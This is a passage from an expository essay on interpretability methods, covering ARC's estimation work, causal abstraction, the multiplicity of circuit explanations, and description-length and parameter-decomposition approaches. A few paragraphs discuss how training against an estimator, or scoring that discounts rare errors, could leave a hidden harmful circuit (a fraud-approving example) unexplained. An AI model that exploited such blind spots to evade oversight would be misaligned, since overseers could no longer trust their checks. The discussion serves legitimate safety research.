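Even a weak correlation among the omitted terms can make their total large. Suppose again that 10,000 omitted terms each add or subtract 0.001, but that on every input some shared cause favours one sign, and each term takes that sign 55% of the time. About 5,500 terms then have the favoured sign and 4,500 have the other, so the total is about 1 in size, ten times what is typical for independent terms. The correlation is hard to detect by comparing two terms, because they have the same sign on 50.5% of inputs instead of 50%, and a researcher would need about 40,000 inputs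 to notice the difference. Removing all the terms together would reveal the problem with far fewer inputs, but only if the shared cause is at work on the inputs she tests.

Gross and colleagues checked for such relationships in the model that finds the largest number. The entries of its four leftover matrices roughly follow a bell curve, as random noise would. They replaced these entries with random ones of the same sizes and multiplied the matrices together, repeating this 100 times. The largest error was typically about 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The model's real error was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher.

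So the leftovers weren't independent, even though each matrix looked random. The errors were larger for larger numbers, and the researchers suspect that training explains this. When the largest number in a sequence is high, the others are usually further below it, so an error in the scores is less likely to change the answer, and training would do less to remove it.

In this case, the presumption of independence still gave a much better estimate of the error than the worst case did. Its estimate was about 30% too low, while the quickly computed limit based on singular values was 23 times too high. But underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for someone who wants reassurance. This was also a single matrix product in a one-layer model, and we don't know whether the assumption would work as well in a language model.

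The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its method doesn't yet work for trained networks. The method treats activations as roughly following a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures. In a trained network, particular relationships among many neurons may matter much more. The researchers suspect that the method will need "advice" about which relationships to track, and that this advice will have to be updated at every training step.

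So far this is hard even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The Center admits that the field isn't close to fully understanding them. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) said that it can be surprisingly difficult to estimate these models' performance from their weights as accurately as sampling does.

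The researchers still believe that it is possible in general. Their "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling, using the same amount of computation. The algorithm must reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose it estimates from the explanation that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the algorithm's estimate should stay very close to 0 because nothing in the explanation indicates that other inputs would give the same output. If the network always outputs 1, the estimate will be badly wrong until someone supplies the missing part of the explanation.

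These explanations don't have to be short or readable. The Alignment Research Center expects that they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. This approach avoids the problem of compression by not trying to compress the network. An explanation that long isn't a mechanistic account in the usual sense, and people would have to trust the algorithm that processes it.

Using the estimates in training could also make them less accurate. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophes is acceptably low. Training could lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer, or it could leave them as common as before but link their causes in a way the estimator doesn't track. For example, three failures that look independent might always happen together. The plan therefore requires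 an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained against it, and nobody has yet built one for a trained network of any useful size.

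## Choosing between different accounts of the same network

Two accounts of a network can both be short and pass the same tests, yet describe different mechanisms. This can happen even in a tiny network that computes XOR. XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

- neuron 1 = ReLU(a + b)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)
- output = 3 × neuron 1 − 4 × neuron 2

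If both inputs are 0, the neurons and the output are 0. If only one input is 1, the neurons are 1 and 0.5, and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. If both inputs are 1, the neurons are 2 and 1.5, and the output is 6 − 6 = 0.

Two researchers agree that the network detects whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and combines these facts into "at least one but not both". They disagree about which neuron detects which fact. One claims that neuron 1 detects whether at least one input is 1, because its activation is then above 0.5, and that neuron 2 detects whether both are, because its activation is then above 1. The other claims that neuron 1 detects whether both inputs are 1, because its activation is then above 1.5, and that neuron 2 detects whether at least one is, because its activation is then above 0.25. Both accounts fit every activation and output on all four possible inputs, and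 they are equally long.

An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose both inputs are 0 and we set neuron 1 to 1, its value when one input is 1. On the first account, neuron 1 now signals "at least one", so the output should change to 1. On the second, neuron 1 still signals "not both", so the output should stay at 0. The network's actual output is 3. If any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, the first account is right about this swap and every other swap of this kind, and the second is wrong.

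### Causal abstraction

The general form of this test is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and changes to either one have matching effects on the other. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines this by requiring that changing the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the change, making it in the algorithm and running the algorithm. In practice, researchers use interchange interventions, like those proposed for checking substitute models, and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

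The map can be as simple as "neuron 1 above 0.5 means at least one", but such simple maps rarely work for trained networks. Geiger and others trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. They found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the two checks, but after they rotated a layer's activation space, the checks appeared along the new axes. Researchers therefore have to decide which maps to allow, and their decision can affect whether they find a given algorithm in a network.

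### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many accounts fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answers by themselves. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates that fit its neurons' activations and found an average of 535.8 ways to assign them, for a total of about 45,500 accounts.

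This search did not use interventions, so both accounts of the two-neuron network would have passed it. Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched it under interventions. They tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR they had listed. Both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more accounts. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of causal matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that classifies handwritten digits as zero or one, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

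These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. But if a network has a backup circuit, two circuits may each be enough to produce the behaviour, and both accounts can be true. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from the small random noise added in training, so a wrong account has few chances to fail. The two different algorithms that both passed the causal test are harder to explain away.

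Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that an account of a network be unique. Physicists can describe the same mechanics with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which use different basic quantities but give identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use any account that lets them do so. This seems right as long as the accounts agree on all the inputs people will use them for, but accounts that agree on four inputs, or on 1,000 prompts, may still disagree on others.

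### Different circuits for the same computation

Some of the variety among circuits may come from the search for them rather than from the network. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence. After "A B C D" and some other tokens, the prompt repeated "A B C", and the right continuation was "D". The researchers kept the task the same but drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control group. They ran the search three times for each model and token group, which gave 75 circuits.

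Connections found with one band also helped with the others, even though the circuits for different bands contained different connections and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also did no clear harm. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits, so Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable sets of connections. They call the apparent differences between bands "phantom specialization".

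To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the methods detected the difference in all six. Real differences also occur in ordinary models. The entity-binding circuit that Rai and colleagues found using questions about the first item in a list did badly on questions about the eighth.

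The result depends on testing circuits strictly. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. This adds connections that the search excluded, which raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected connections, running several searches, and trusting the connections that appear in most of them. Their comparison covers connections between whole components, so a model could still process rare and common tokens differently inside a component.

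Two circuits with different connections may be samples of one mechanism, and researchers can check this by testing each circuit on the other's inputs. This partly addresses the worry that a network has no unique explanation, but the test doesn't help when two accounts give different algorithms for the same circuit.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction is meant to settle such cases, and how well it can do so depends on which maps it allows between network and algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

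The proof relies mainly on two of its assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations and work out the value of any variable in any algorithm. The second is that in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. After a swap, the map can therefore pick an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map then computes the algorithm itself, so a perfect score is no longer evidence about the network.

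The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the two names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly, even when the models' weights were random. With linear maps, the match was close only in fully trained models, and it improved roughly as the models got better at the task. That makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this intuition formally.

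A map may exist even if nobody can find it. Even the nonlinear map scored only about 50% for one algorithm in a simpler task. The name-completion map also scored low on names that were not in its training data.

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem by appealing to what makes explanations good in general. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives someone control over the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Suppose we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and faces by saying that she checks each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect her to manage pairs of arrows too. A map that is effectively a lookup table gives us no reason to expect anything about new inputs. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial part.

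So researchers can defend against this by restricting the map and by testing it on new inputs. Restricting it to linear functions isn't completely safe. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also find spurious pathways, by linking causally unrelated features so that they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a rotation combined with a further linear step made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Too strict a limit, however, would miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

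### Charging for the corrections

A complicated map is a kind of hidden length. The algorithm may fit on one line, but the map that connects it to the network may need millions of parameters, and the usual scores don't count them. Minimum description length, a principle from statistics, does count them. It ranks accounts by

total length = length of the account + length of the corrections,

where the corrections are whatever someone would need, in addition to the account, to recover exactly what the network does on a given set of inputs. Both lengths are in bits. The total for a particular account is easy to calculate once someone has fixed a way of writing things down, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which concerns the shortest of all possible programs.

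Suppose one account takes 1,000 bits and needs 50,000 bits of corrections, while another takes 20,000 bits and needs 5,000. The totals are 51,000 and 25,000, so the second account has the lower total even though it is 20 times longer. Now suppose that listing the network's outputs with no account at all takes 60,000 bits, all of which count as corrections. Leaving things out of an account doesn't improve its total by itself, because the corrections have to supply whatever is missing. The 1,000-bit account's total is only 15% lower than the total with no account.

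In the restaurant network from the first section, the rule "recommend when praise outnumbers complaint" gave the wrong verdict on four of 200 reviews. A correction can either list those four reviews or replace the rule with the exact formula. There are about 65 million ways to choose four reviews out of 200, so identifying them takes 26 bits, plus 8 bits to record that there are four. The exact formula for reviews without quotations, p − 1.1c + 0.2e, needs eight more characters than p − c, or 64 bits at 8 bits per character. With 200 reviews, the list is the shorter correction, at 34 bits. With 2,000 reviews and 40 exceptions, the list takes about 290 bits, so the formula is shorter. The more often an omitted part matters, the fewer reviews it takes before describing that part needs fewer bits than listing the exceptions.

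This also answers an objection from Méloux and colleagues, who doubt that simplicity can pick out one account and ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. A lead of one node may be worth only a few bits. If code lengths reflect how plausible accounts seemed beforehand, each bit only doubles the odds, so such a small lead is weak evidence. A lead of 26,000 bits is much stronger evidence. The two accounts of the XOR network tie if the corrections cover only ordinary runs, but the first scores better once they also cover swaps.

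In an early use of the idea, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argued that researchers using sparse autoencoders should look for a short description of the activations, which isn't the same as having few active features. Naming one feature takes 10 bits if the dictionary has 1,024 features, and 24 bits if it has 16.8 million. Naming five features from the small dictionary therefore takes 50 bits, while naming three from the large one takes 72. On images of handwritten digits, features that represent pieces of pen stroke scored better on the paper's measure than features that represent tiny fragments or whole memorised digits.

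### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the same principle to a network's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and look for several lists of the same length, called components, that add up to it. They train the components to meet three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's actual weights.
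- **Minimality:** on any given input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves few layers and, within each matrix, few channels of the kind that singular value decomposition finds.

A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) is the sum of one with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). If only the first number in an input is nonzero, the first component is enough. The matrix is also the sum of two copies of itself, each multiplied by one half. This second split is just as faithful, but the minimality and simplicity conditions rule it out because every input needs both copies and each copy is as complicated as the original matrix.

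Braun and colleagues' condition on faithfulness is stricter than the usual one for circuits, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Under their condition, the components make up all the weights apart from a small training error, so an account leaves out only the components that nobody has explained yet. If a model stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights across several layers, they would want a single component for that fact. Researchers could then delete that component without changing how the model handles inputs where it doesn't use the fact.

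To train for minimality, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them until the output matches the full network's. Because the method relies on gradients, it can underestimate the importance of a component that has a working backup, as described in the section on how omitted parts act together.

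Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One of the networks computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions over several layers. The method was too computationally demanding for anything much larger, because every component is as big as the whole network. For a model with 140 gigabytes of weights, 1,000 components would need 140 terabytes.

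*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needs less memory because it divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and groups them afterwards. Each piece of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be stored as two vectors, which takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows, which allows it to represent computations in superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares a later version of the method to singular value decomposition, but the later version chooses pieces by their effects on the rest of the network, including its nonlinear steps.

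In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), each piece has a direction v that it reads from, a direction u that it writes to, and a factor g that is zero whenever the piece doesn't matter. Given an activation x, the piece adds g × (v·x) along u. Two pieces with identical weights could therefore play different roles if they matter in different contexts. A full description has to include the rule for g, which makes the description longer.

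### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use description length to decide when a new way of dividing up a network is an improvement. They split an account's description length into representation complexity, which is the length needed to write down the parts and how they connect, and interpretation complexity, which is the length needed to explain those parts in terms a person understands.

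Their example is a classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each part or connection.

| Way of dividing the classifier | Parts and connections | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour part reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

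The last version removes a connection that the colour part doesn't need, so the classifier behaves as before and the description is 80 bits shorter. Gauderis and colleagues propose a parsimony criterion for such changes: a new division gives a shorter explanation overall only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Someone can now explain colour without mentioning animals, so interpretation should get no harder and the change passes. It would have failed if explaining the new parts had taken 100 extra bits.

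They also set a limit on error and look for the simplest account within it, rather than minimising the total of the two lengths. If the limit were 10,000 bits of corrections, the 1,000-bit account from the earlier example would fail, even though it is short. They apply the limit to each part of the network as well as to its final output, so that large errors in two parts don't go unnoticed when they cancel out.

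### Objections to description length

A description's length depends on the language it is in. The values of 8 and 16 bits used in the table are arbitrary, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge. If each part or connection counted as 80 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would have the shortest description, at 2,288 bits, and the version in the last row would take 2,320. Some comparisons come out the same whatever values are chosen. For example, the last version is always shorter than the one above it because it has fewer parts and fewer parameters. Changing from one general-purpose language to another can also alter a length by up to a fixed amount, which may be larger than the difference between two accounts.

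Gauderis and colleagues accept that the shortest description may be hard to read, and suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that any compression under such a code satisfies the parsimony criterion. The proof is useful only if the code reflects what people find easy to understand, and someone still has to find out which structures those are. Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have made much more progress on reducing representation complexity than on interpretation complexity, which has no agreed measure.

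For anyone worried about safety, the most serious objection is that rare mistakes add very little to an account's score. Suppose a model approves or rejects payments, and a hidden circuit makes it approve one fraudulent payment in a million. An account that omits the circuit needs only one correction, which takes about 20 bits to pick out that payment from the million. If describing the circuit takes 500 bits, the account with the lowest total will omit it and list the payment as an unexplained exception. If the payment isn't among the inputs that researchers used to calculate the score, omitting the circuit adds no bits.

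Researchers could penalize mistakes more heavily when they matter more. The framework of Gauderis and colleagues allows this because its users choose how to measure error and on which inputs. With a penalty of 1,000 bits for each wrongly approved payment, describing the circuit would be worthwhile. But researchers would have to know in advance which mistakes are dangerous, and have at least one input on which the model makes them.
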